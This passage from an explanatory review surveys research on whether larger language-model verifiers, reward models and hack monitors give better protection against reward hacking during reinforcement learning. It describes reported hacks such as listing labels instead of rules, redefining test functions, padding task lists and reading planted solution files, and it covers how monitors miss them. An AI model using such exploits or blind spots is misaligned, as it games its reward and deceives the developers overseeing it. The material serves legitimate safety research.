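# Do larger language-model verifiers give proportionally better protection against reward hacking?

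## What does it mean for a verifier to protect against reward hacking?

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting errors or gaps in the reward instead of doing the task as intended. It arises in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer is often another language model, called a verifier, because many tasks have no answer key and human graders are expensive. The model being trained is called the policy. Verifiers make mistakes, which the policy may learn to exploit if it trains for long enough. A larger verifier, one with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), usually makes fewer mistakes. Researchers define protection in several ways, and how much a larger verifier helps depends on the definition.

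### How the training works

A training step starts with a prompt, such as a school mathematics problem. The policy generates several answers, with some randomness so that they differ. A verifier or an ordinary program scores each answer. The algorithm then makes the policy slightly more likely to produce the higher-scoring answers and slightly less likely to produce the lower-scoring ones. This repeats with new prompts, typically for hundreds of steps.

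Most of the recent experiments do this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, trains an extra model alongside the policy to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the extra model and compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. Write $\mu$ for the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. An answer $i$ that earns the reward $r_i$ then gets the advantage

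$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

and the update pushes its probability up or down accordingly. Suppose two answers out of eight earn 1 and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If seven of the eight had passed, an accepted answer would get only +0.38. Since everything depends on this comparison, GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than older methods, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains; the *DeepSeekMath* runs used 64. Nothing in the formula refers to whether an answer is right. As Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, point out, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, mistakes included.

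Training moves the policy away from where it began, and the usual gauge of that distance is the KL divergence. For a policy $\pi$ and its starting point $\pi_0$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

the average, over answers $y$ that the current policy writes, of how much likelier the answer has become on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when nothing has changed. At 3 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) the policy's answers are typically about 20 times as likely as they were at the start. GRPO in its original form includes a penalty on this distance, which keeps the policy near its starting point. Many hacking experiments switch the penalty off and only record the distance.

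KL is an imperfect measure of how much optimization has changed a model's behaviour. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which set the pattern for much of this research, plots true reward against KL. It also reports that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than the simpler method of sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. KL can be small even when a targeted change has altered behaviour a great deal, and large when nothing of interest has changed. It is therefore better suited to comparing runs of the same method than to comparing different methods.

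### A reward hack, and why the training log does not show it

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that separates the two, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car." Several models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes listed the trains' labels instead (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on). The checker tested only whether the answer gave every train in the problem its correct label, so the lists passed. When the researchers renamed the trains and checked again, real rules still worked and the lists failed. They then trained two copies of one model, changing only the checker. With the original checker, a gap between the reward and the score on the renamed problems opened midway through training and kept widening, while with a checker that used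 the renamed problems, the gap stayed near zero.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes the general case with two variables, where $R = 1$ when the verifier accepts an answer and $c = 1$ when the answer is correct. A hack is an answer with $R = 1$ and $c = 0$. The average reward is the share of answers the verifier accepts, including hacks, so it can rise while the share of correct answers falls. If a policy's answers are 40% correct and 10% hacks, and the verifier rejects the rest, the average reward is 0.50. If training shifts the mix to 30% correct and 50% hacks, the average reward rises to 0.80 even though fewer answers are correct.

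The record of a training run doesn't show whether the verifier is accepting hacks. Moya and colleagues proved that, without outside information about correctness, the prompts, answers and verdicts follow the same distribution whether the accepted answers are all correct or include some hacks. Measuring protection therefore requires a gold evaluator, a second assessor that plays no part in the training.

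In school mathematics, the answer key can serve this purpose. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human opinion and trained smaller models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b in the same role. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

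Some of these "gold" evaluators are less reliable than the name suggests. The panel's members scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with human graders (macro-F1), which is roughly how well human graders agree with one another. Some of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained ended up fooling gpt-oss-120b itself. When the gold evaluator is a language model, a good result may mean only that the policy has found a flaw that the verifier and the evaluator share.

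### Judges and monitors

A verifier can do one of two jobs. One is to act as a judge, whose verdict or score is the reward the policy trains on. A reward model is a judge trained on examples of which answers people, or a stand-in for people, prefer.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of a judge accepting a wrong answer. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters was solving a problem about three children who draw pictures. It correctly found that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The solution was fluent and correct until that last line. The judge, a model with 7 billion parameters that saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer, scored the solution 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was high enough for the solution to be accepted and earn nearly full reward.

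*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces an agent benchmark, used a language-model judge as part of the reward in some training experiments. The agent learned to fill its actions with strings that looked like increasingly complex code, and the judge passed them. Adding a style check stopped the exploit without a larger judge.

A monitor flags suspected hacks, while a separate reward scores the task. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a policy with 4 billion parameters to write programs. The policy earned 3 points when its program passed a set of tests and half a point when the code compiled. It could cheat by redefining the function that runs the tests so that any program would pass. A much larger language model rated each answer from 0 to 10 for signs of cheating, and ratings above a threshold counted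 as flags. The researchers tried either subtracting a penalty from a flagged answer's reward or removing the answer from the training batch.

When a judge mistakes a hack for a good answer, that mistake creates the hack's reward, whereas a monitor that misses a hack leaves in place a reward the task had already given. A monitor can therefore miss most kinds of bad answer and still be useful, provided it detects the hacks that the task rewards.

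### Counting a verifier's errors

A false positive is a bad output that a judge accepts, and a false negative is a good output that it rejects. These meanings are reversed for a monitor, because its "positive" is a flag. In Wong and colleagues' paper, for example, a "false positive" is an honest answer that the monitor flagged. It is clearer to call a monitor's errors missed hacks and false alarms. Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces missed hacks but increases false alarms, so neither rate is very informative without the other. Wong and colleagues set their standard threshold at a false-alarm rate of 5% on a validation set.

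Papers also use different denominators for false positives. Gupta and Joshi define the false-positive rate as the share of incorrect answers that the verifier rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate verifiers with the majority vote of their panel on medical answers, and reported that GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel in 82.9% of judgements, with 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. These figures add up to 100%, so the 10.3% is a share of all judgements. If half of the judgements concerned something the answer had failed to do, GPT-4o-mini would have wrongly accepted about one in five of those.

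Many verifiers give a score instead of a yes or no, so their error rates depend on the cut-off chosen. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't require a cut-off. It is the chance that the verifier scores a random correct output above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.83. In Wang's experiments, the judges' AUC before training lay between 0.68 and 0.89. A judge's AUC depends on which policy wrote the answers. The same judge with 1.5 billion parameters reached 0.74 on answers from a small policy and 0.68 on answers from a larger one.

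### Five yardsticks of protection

The easiest way to evaluate a verifier is to measure its accuracy on a fixed set of labelled answers. But this doesn't test what happens in training, when the policy changes its answers in response to the verifier. Wong and colleagues tried several monitors that did about equally well on a fixed set and found that they differed in how well they worked once training began. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, compared two related judges of equal size. Policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one run. Accuracy on fixed answers is still somewhat informative. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, while judges at 92% or more improved it.

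Onset is the training step at which hacking passes a set threshold. Wang defined it through the "fooled fraction"

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0},$$

where FPR is the judge's current false-positive rate and $\text{FPR}_0$ its rate before training. A judge that accepted 20% of wrong answers at the start and accepts 60% now has $h = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. Onset is the first step at which $h$ reaches 0.5 and stays there for two measurements in a row; Wang also used 0.3. Lyu and colleagues counted something else, the share of all outputs that pass the judge by one particular trick, and put onset at a much smaller rise. The step numbers of the two papers are not comparable.

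The plateau is the level at which hacking settles late in training, which Wang measured as the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150. Subtracting the starting rate isolates what training added, but it can make a weak judge look better than it is. At $h = 0.5$, a judge that began by accepting 45% of wrong answers accepts about 73%, while one that began at 16% accepts 58%. The raw rate is therefore also needed to show how many wrong answers get through.

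The best true quality reached is the highest score the policy gets from the gold evaluator at any point in the run. It matters to a developer who checks the policy regularly and keeps the best version. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the final version alongside the best one. This measure also needs a baseline, because a policy may fail to improve for reasons unrelated to the verifier. Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy showed no clear gain even then, so we cannot attribute its flat accuracy to a judge.

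Mahmoud and colleagues define the exploitation rate for rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training verifier had newly begun to credit and measured what share of them, by weight, all three reference judges rejected. If a policy newly earns credit worth 10 points and all three judges reject criteria worth 4 of them, the rate is 40%. Because the judges must be unanimous, this is a lower bound on the real rate. The rate also doesn't measure the number of wrong credits. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, policies collected about seven times as many wrong credits as with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, but late in training the exploitation rate was only about three to four times as high.

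A verifier can do better on one of these measures without doing better on another. Liu and colleagues trained policies against answer-only judges, which give a score without writing out any reasoning, ranging from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The larger judges generally delayed the hacking and let the policy reach a higher peak of true quality, but by the end of training every policy was hacking severely, whatever the size of its judge. A larger judge therefore helps a developer who can recognise the peak and stop there, but adds very little for one who watches only the judge's own scores and trains to the end.

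### Returns to size

The return to size is the change in a yardstick for each doubling of the verifier's parameters. If a yardstick moves from $Y_1$ to $Y_2$ as the verifier grows from $N_1$ to $N_2$ parameters, the return is

$$\frac{Y_2 - Y_1}{\log_2 (N_2/N_1)}.$$

For example, the AUC of Wang's Qwen2.5 judges on the smaller policy's answers was 0.740 with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.844 with 3 billion and 0.885 with 7 billion. The gain per doubling of parameters fell from 0.104 between 1.5 and 3 billion to about 0.034 between 3 and 7 billion, where AUC rose by 0.041 over 1.22 doublings.

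Doublings are the natural unit for measuring model size because sizes span a wide range and their effects often look regular on that scale. Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients of their curves changed roughly logarithmically with the reward model's parameter count, so each doubling changed them by a roughly constant amount.

A constant gain per doubling can sound like a proportional return. These invented figures for a monitor show why it is not one:

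| Parameters (billions) | Hacks caught | Gain from this doubling | Gain per added billion | Share of earlier misses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 60% | 10 points | 10 points | 20% |
| 4 | 70% | 10 points | 5 points | 25% |
| 8 | 80% | 10 points | 2.5 points | 33% |
| 16 | 90% | 10 points | 1.25 points | 50% |

Each doubling of the monitor's size adds the same 10 percentage points to its catch rate, so each added billion parameters contributes half as much as in the previous doubling. Yet each doubling removes a growing share of the remaining missed hacks, from a fifth at the first doubling to half at the last. A monitor that already catches more than half of hacks cannot catch twice as many by doubling in size. The step at which hacking begins has no such ceiling. If each doubling of a judge's size delayed hacking from step 20 to step 40 to step 80, protection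 by that measure would be exactly proportional to size. Anyone claiming that protection grows in proportion to size therefore needs to specify how they measure protection and whether they count size in parameters or doublings.

A claim about verifier size also has to specify which parameters are counted. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters in total, with about 3 billion active for each token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active number largely determines the computation per token. Comparisons are cleanest within one family of models, where size is the main difference. On Mahmoud and colleagues' medical answers, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel in 90% of judgements and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 62%, although GPT-OSS-20B has a third fewer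 parameters in total.

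## How much better are larger models at spotting hacks in fixed outputs?

Tests on fixed, labelled outputs let researchers compare the error rates of smaller and larger verifiers on identical inputs. In most of these tests, the verifier judges whether an answer is correct. A newer group tests whether it can spot hacks, which are harder to label because an agent that fails without trying to cheat can still get a high score.

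### Checking answers to problems with known solutions

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Every model wrote answers and checked the answers of all 15 models. The verifier reasoned about each answer before calling it correct or incorrect. The main score was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of incorrect answers rejected. A verifier that accepts everything scores 0.5.

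Verifiers accepted more correct answers on easier problems, but their rejection of wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Case studies suggest one reason is that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so their own mistakes on hard problems can lead them to reject correct answers.

Wrong answers were harder to detect when a stronger model had written them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison included only problems on which every model had written at least one wrong answer, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from harder problems. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a verifier can notice, whereas strong models may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake. Qwen3-32B has less than half as many parameters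 as Qwen2.5-72B, so parameter count is a poor guide when comparing the capability of models from different generations.

The verifier's own ability to solve problems also mattered, but how much depended on the problems' difficulty and subject. On problems of medium difficulty, which the 15 models solved 40–50% of the time on average, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own success rate. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at about 0.65, and on hard knowledge and reasoning problems it barely rose. On easy problems, balanced accuracy rose more steeply once the verifier could solve about 90% of problems itself.

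Zhou and colleagues compared a stronger verifier, GPT-4o, with a weaker one, Qwen2.5-7B, by keeping only the answers each one accepted. GPT-4o had its largest advantage on medium-difficulty problems with answers from weak or mid-strength models. The advantage shrank on very easy and very hard problems, and on answers from strong models, even though Qwen2.5-7B did not do well in those cases. On answers from Qwen2.5-72B, filtering with either verifier raised accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

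Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error a larger verifier avoids. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) examined models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger verifiers were more accurate and rejected fewer correct answers. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers changed less consistently but often rose with size, particularly when the verifier and the answering model came from the same family. Suppose half the answers are correct. A small verifier that accepts 70% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones is right 70% of the time. A larger one that accepts 95% and 35% is right 80% of the time, but it accepts more of the wrong answers that a policy can exploit. Gains in accuracy can therefore overstate the gain in protection. The family effect matters in practice because developers may well train a small model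 against a larger one from the same series.

### Monitors of different sizes

Few experiments vary the size of a monitor that looks for hacks. In one, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with a deliberate loophole. Either the prompt gave away the answer, disguised as a problem number, or the reward function accepted any negative number. Monitors then read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, for signs of exploitation. To label hacks, the researchers either replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model still succeeded, or rescored the output with the loophole closed.

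They compared Qwen2.5 monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters on eight hacking models. Larger monitors did better in every case, but going from 14 to 72 billion, about 2.4 doublings, added little for such a large increase. The judges in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* showed a similar flattening at smaller sizes. Stronger hacking models were also harder to catch. Some had learned to solve the problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result, which leaves very little in the reasoning for a monitor of any size to find.

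A different method beat the largest monitor. Wang and colleagues cut off the chain of thought at several points, forced the model to answer, and measured how often the early answer earned the reward. A model that copies a leaked answer can produce it almost immediately, whereas an honest solver needs most of its reasoning. In one test on mathematics this method reached an F1 score near 1, against about 0.7 for the 72-billion-parameter monitor. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacks caught.)

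*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) studied whether monitors can tell a hack from an honest failure. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and its score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by dropping unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work. It could also get some quantities wrong, mark everything complete in good faith, and reach the same inflated score. Kezendirane labelled the episodes by replaying every action and checking for the two forms of cheating. One monitor prompt named only those two forms, while the other defined manipulation by its effect on the score.

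| Monitor | Prompt | Exploit attempts caught | False alarms on honest failures | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | two named forms | 2 of 14 | 4 of 35 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | effect on score | 0 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | two named forms | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | effect on score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | two named forms | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.84 |
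| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | effect on score | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.80 |

The AUC here measures how well a monitor separates exploit attempts from honest failures that had an inflated score. Between 3 and 8 billion parameters it rose by 0.13 or 0.14, roughly 0.1 per doubling. Changing the prompt mostly shifted the 8-billion-parameter monitor's errors between missed exploits and false alarms, while Gemini separated the two groups better under either prompt. Gemini comes from a different family and was far better at the task itself, so the experiment doesn't show that size explains its advantage. The estimates are also rough because there were only 14 exploit attempts. The 95% interval around Gemini's AUC of 0.80 runs from 0.66 to 0.93. A program with two simple rules, one for each known form of cheating, caught all 14 with one false alarm.

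Gemini was the better monitor on average, but it missed an exploit that no prompt named. The agent raised the share of completed orders by adding orders from outside the task and completing those. Gemini flagged none of 25 scripted examples, although its explanations usually described the extra work correctly. When the 8-billion-parameter monitor read the full action log, it flagged all 25 examples and none of 25 honest failures. But all of its explanations wrongly described the agent as removing required orders, so it seems to have mistaken an addition for a removal and flagged the right examples by accident.

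### Stronger monitors and longer transcripts

The larger benchmarks of hack detection mostly compare models from different companies, so they show how much the choice of monitor matters but not how much of the difference comes from size. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 5,021 outputs from six datasets. AUC ranged from 0.817 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.962 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. At the same threshold, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite raised false alarms on 2.2% of clean outputs and GPT-5 Nano on 35.3%. The closest comparison by size is between two Llama 4 models. Maverick, which has more total parameters, reached an AUC of 0.936, compared with 0.890 for Scout, with almost the same false-alarm rate.

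Four of the stronger monitors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long transcripts, in which agents use tools over many turns. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced one of these datasets, TRACE. It contains 517 synthetic coding conversations, 268 of them with hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the conversations and three software engineers checked them. When monitors saw one conversation at a time, GPT-5.2 had the best "detection rate", 45%. Kimi K2 Thinking followed with 37%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

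The detection rate is a macro-F1 score, which averages the F1 for hacked conversations and the F1 for clean ones, so these percentages are not shares of hacks caught. A monitor that never flagged anything would score about 33% on TRACE, and one that guessed by coin flip would score about 50%. The low scores are partly due to models rarely flagging conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 was right every time it flagged one but caught very few hacks.

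Monitors did better when given several conversations together. GPT-5.2 rose to 63%, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 34 percentage points when given ten at a time. Monitors also identified the type of hack more accurately when 90% of the conversations in a group were clean than when 25% were. GRPO already produces a group of answers to every prompt, so a monitor could make such comparisons during training without extra samples. The benefit might fade as hacking becomes common, because few clean answers would remain for comparison.

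Deshpande and colleagues did not vary model size. Comparing their results with those of Quan and colleagues suggests that the test procedure can matter as much as the model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model, was 82.5% accurate on the two long-transcript datasets combined. Even if it made no mistakes on the other dataset, it must have classified at least 68% of the TRACE conversations correctly when judging them one at a time. It is unlikely to be a much better monitor than GPT-5.2, so the prompt and the definition of a hack probably account for much of the difference.

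Detection also depends on the kind of hack. In TRACE, monitors were good at identifying changes to tests but poor at recognising leaked information or misuse of tools. They often excused a hack because the user had accepted the result. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that language-model judges were highly effective on programming tasks where the cheating was unambiguous, and that hidden tests added little. A larger monitor has little room to do better on such cases.

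OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared many monitors across 13 evaluations, some of which involve reward hacking. Larger and more capable monitors were generally better at monitoring GPT-5 Thinking. Monitors that reason before giving a verdict also improved when they reasoned longer. But size and general capability varied together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

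In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the observed model's chain of thought than when they saw only its actions and final answer. When watching o4-mini, monitors also improved faster with longer reasoning if they could see its chain of thought. At similar capability, a smaller observed model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, although the smaller model used more computation.

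Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI already uses such monitors to detect reward hacking. They also corrected a flaw in the original metric, which could treat random variation in a model's answers as behaviour that a monitor should have detected. This noise had caused an apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run.

### Planting hacks to get reliable labels

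A monitor's measured accuracy depends on the labels, and both people and language models make labelling mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids much of this problem by having the designer plant hacks that software can detect, so nobody has to interpret the transcript afterwards. A software layer handles every action the agent takes and, for each planted hack, computes a function $h(o, a)$, which equals 1 if action $a$ after observation $o$ triggers the hack and 0 otherwise.

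*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applies this to 89 command-line tasks for agents. It places the reference solution and the tests in a folder called "admin", along with a note saying what the files are for. Monitoring programs record any attempt to read or change those files, and a script collects the records when the agent has finished.

Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol triggered a hack in 34.5% of tasks. A general warning to avoid hacks reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open solution or test files reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% under the general warning, and it still opened the folder in 16.3% of tasks after being explicitly told not to read it.

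Every recorded hack is a real access to a planted file, but an agent that cheats in another way counts as clean. The hack rates are therefore lower bounds, and a monitor that caught one of these other hacks would appear to have raised a false alarm. Accessing a planted file also isn't always deceptive. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the test file and offered to redo the task without it. Roth and colleagues measured how often agents hack. They did not measure how well monitors detect hacks or compare verifier sizes, but other researchers could do so with the 2,225 released transcripts.

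### Why a few percentage points can matter

How often the policy hacks also determines how far a developer can trust a monitor's flags. Let $b$ be the share of outputs that are hacks, $c$ the share of hacks the monitor catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{bc}{bc + (1-b)f}.$$

Suppose 5% of 10,000 outputs are hacks and the monitor catches 90% of them, which gives 450 correct flags. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 475 of the 9,500 clean outputs, so about 49% of its flags are correct. If a better monitor lowers the false-alarm rate to 2%, false alarms fall to 190 and about 70% of flags are correct. Overall accuracy rises only from 94.8% to 97.6%.

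The same two monitors would look almost identical on a test set in which half the outputs are hacks:

| Share of outputs that are hacks | Correct flags at 5% false alarms | Correct flags at 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 98% |
| 35% | 91% | 96% |
| 5% | 49% | 70% |
| 1% | 15% | 31% |

TRACE, where 52% of conversations contain hacks, is close to the top row. Real hack rates vary widely. When Roth and colleagues ran four models on two other benchmarks, the models hacked at least 78% of the tasks in one and at most 2% in the other. A developer who expects rare hacks therefore needs to measure the false-alarm rate precisely, which takes a large set of clean outputs.

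Raising the catch rate from 90% to 95%, with false alarms still at 5%, halves the number of missed hacks in the example, from 50 to 25, but barely changes the share of flags that are correct (49% to 50%). The reduction in missed hacks may matter more when the monitor is used to keep hacks from earning reward than when people have to review each flag.

### Why accuracy on fixed outputs may not carry over to training

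A fixed test set weights each kind of mistake by how often it occurs in the set, but training can change those frequencies. If a verifier has a blind spot that covers one in a thousand test outputs, removing it would raise accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. But a policy that earns high reward from such outputs will learn to write more of them, and they could eventually make up most of what it produces. Gemini's failure on the padded order lists is this kind of blind spot, because a policy that learned to pad its lists could inflate its score without being flagged.

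The verifier's error rate can also rise without any deliberate exploit. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, verifiers accepted stronger models' mistakes far more often than weaker models' mistakes. As the policy improves, its mistakes may become more like those of the stronger models, and accuracy measured on its early answers would then be out of date.

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026), a study of code verifiers, adds that the usual offline test only weakly predicts how useful a verifier will be. That test counts how often the verifier scores the better of two answers higher. It ignores how far apart the scores are, even though a verifier that ranks every pair correctly can still give the policy too weak a signal to learn from. It also reveals little about how the verifier handles answers that are almost correct, or the new kinds of answers that appear as the policy changes.

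How much a policy improves in training is also an imperfect measure of the verifier, because it depends on the policy's existing abilities and the training algorithm. Some models improve even with random rewards. Venkatkrishna and colleagues therefore made their offline tests harder by adding near-correct programs, programs from stronger models and edits designed to mislead the verifier. These cover more of the cases that arise in training, but the programs still do not change in response to the verifier's mistakes.

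## How does a trained reward model's size change the outcome of training?

To measure how a reward model holds up under optimization, researchers have to optimize against it and score the outputs with a better evaluator. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022 for reward models of many sizes and fitted formulas to the results. The formulas imply that a larger reward model raises the best true quality a policy can reach, mainly by delaying the point where further training lowers that quality. Later experiments found smaller or less regular gains from size.

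### The 2022 experiments

The reward models were versions of GPT-3 with an extra output that gives each answer a single score. The gold evaluator, itself a reward model, labelled the answer it scored higher in each pair as better. Gao and colleagues trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, a range of about ten doublings, on the same 90,000 comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one and tracked the gold score.

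They optimized by reinforcement learning with PPO and by best-of-n sampling, which scores n answers with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one without changing the policy.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, an answer about a tornado from 100, and one about a pothole from 30,000. The reward model scored the tornado answer far above the sponge (0.90 against 0.23), while the gold evaluator scored the tornado answer far below (−0.34 against 0.48). The gold evaluator also makes mistakes, since it rated the pothole answer slightly higher than the sponge. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the clean trends appear only in averages over many prompts.

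### The two laws and where true reward peaks

Let $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$ be the distance the policy has moved, and let $R$ be its average gold score, with the starting policy at zero and the spread of gold scores as the unit. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues found that

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning that

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

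The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how quickly true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it. Each method has its own pair of coefficients. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the new results well when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

To find the peak for reinforcement learning, set the derivative to zero:

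$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

At the peak, $\log d^* = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Substituting this into the law gives $R^* = d^*(\alpha - \alpha + \beta) = \beta d^*$. True reward returns to its starting level when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, at a distance that is always $e \approx 2.7$ times $d^*$.

Some invented values show how much $\beta$ matters. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the true reward peaks at 1.79, where $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$. With the same $\alpha$ and $\beta = 0.3$, it peaks at 3.09, where $d^* \approx 10.3$. Cutting $\beta$ by a quarter raises the peak true reward by 73% and more than doubles the distance the policy can travel before the true reward starts to fall.

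| Distance $d$ | KL (nats) | True reward, $\beta = 0.4$ | True reward, $\beta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) | 2.46 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 0.69 | 3.09 (peak) |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0.00 | 3.05 |

In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ hardly changed with the reward model's size, so Gao and colleagues could use one value for all sizes. $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew, by a roughly constant amount per doubling. (In best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed with size.) A larger reward model therefore helps little if the developer stops training early. It helps more later, at distances where a smaller model's rewards have become misleading.

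If each doubling of the reward model's size lowers $\beta$ by the same amount, the law implies that each doubling raises the peak reward by more than the last. With $\alpha = 1$, the peak is 1.36 at $\beta = 0.5$, 1.79 at 0.4 and 3.09 at 0.3. This can't go on for long, because at $\beta = 0.1$ the formula puts the peak an absurd 810 standard deviations above the start. The law also fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. It describes the range that Gao and colleagues tested but is a poor guide to much larger reward models.

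### Why size affects the decline

Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients as different kinds of error. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus random noise with the same variance as the true reward. Picking answers with high scores then selects equally for true reward and for noise, so true reward rises only half as much as the score. Under simple assumptions about the noise, true reward never starts to fall.

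A decline must have another cause, most likely that the policy's answers stop resembling those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and a policy trained against it will eventually write answers that are too long. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the $\beta$ term to such failures. If they are right, the fall in $\beta$ means that larger reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers, an improvement that a test on familiar answers would mostly miss.

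The policy's size mattered less than the reward model's. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence that stronger policies do not exploit a reward model faster.

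The law also gives a way to compare size with retraining. Suppose a developer splits the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, the final true reward is

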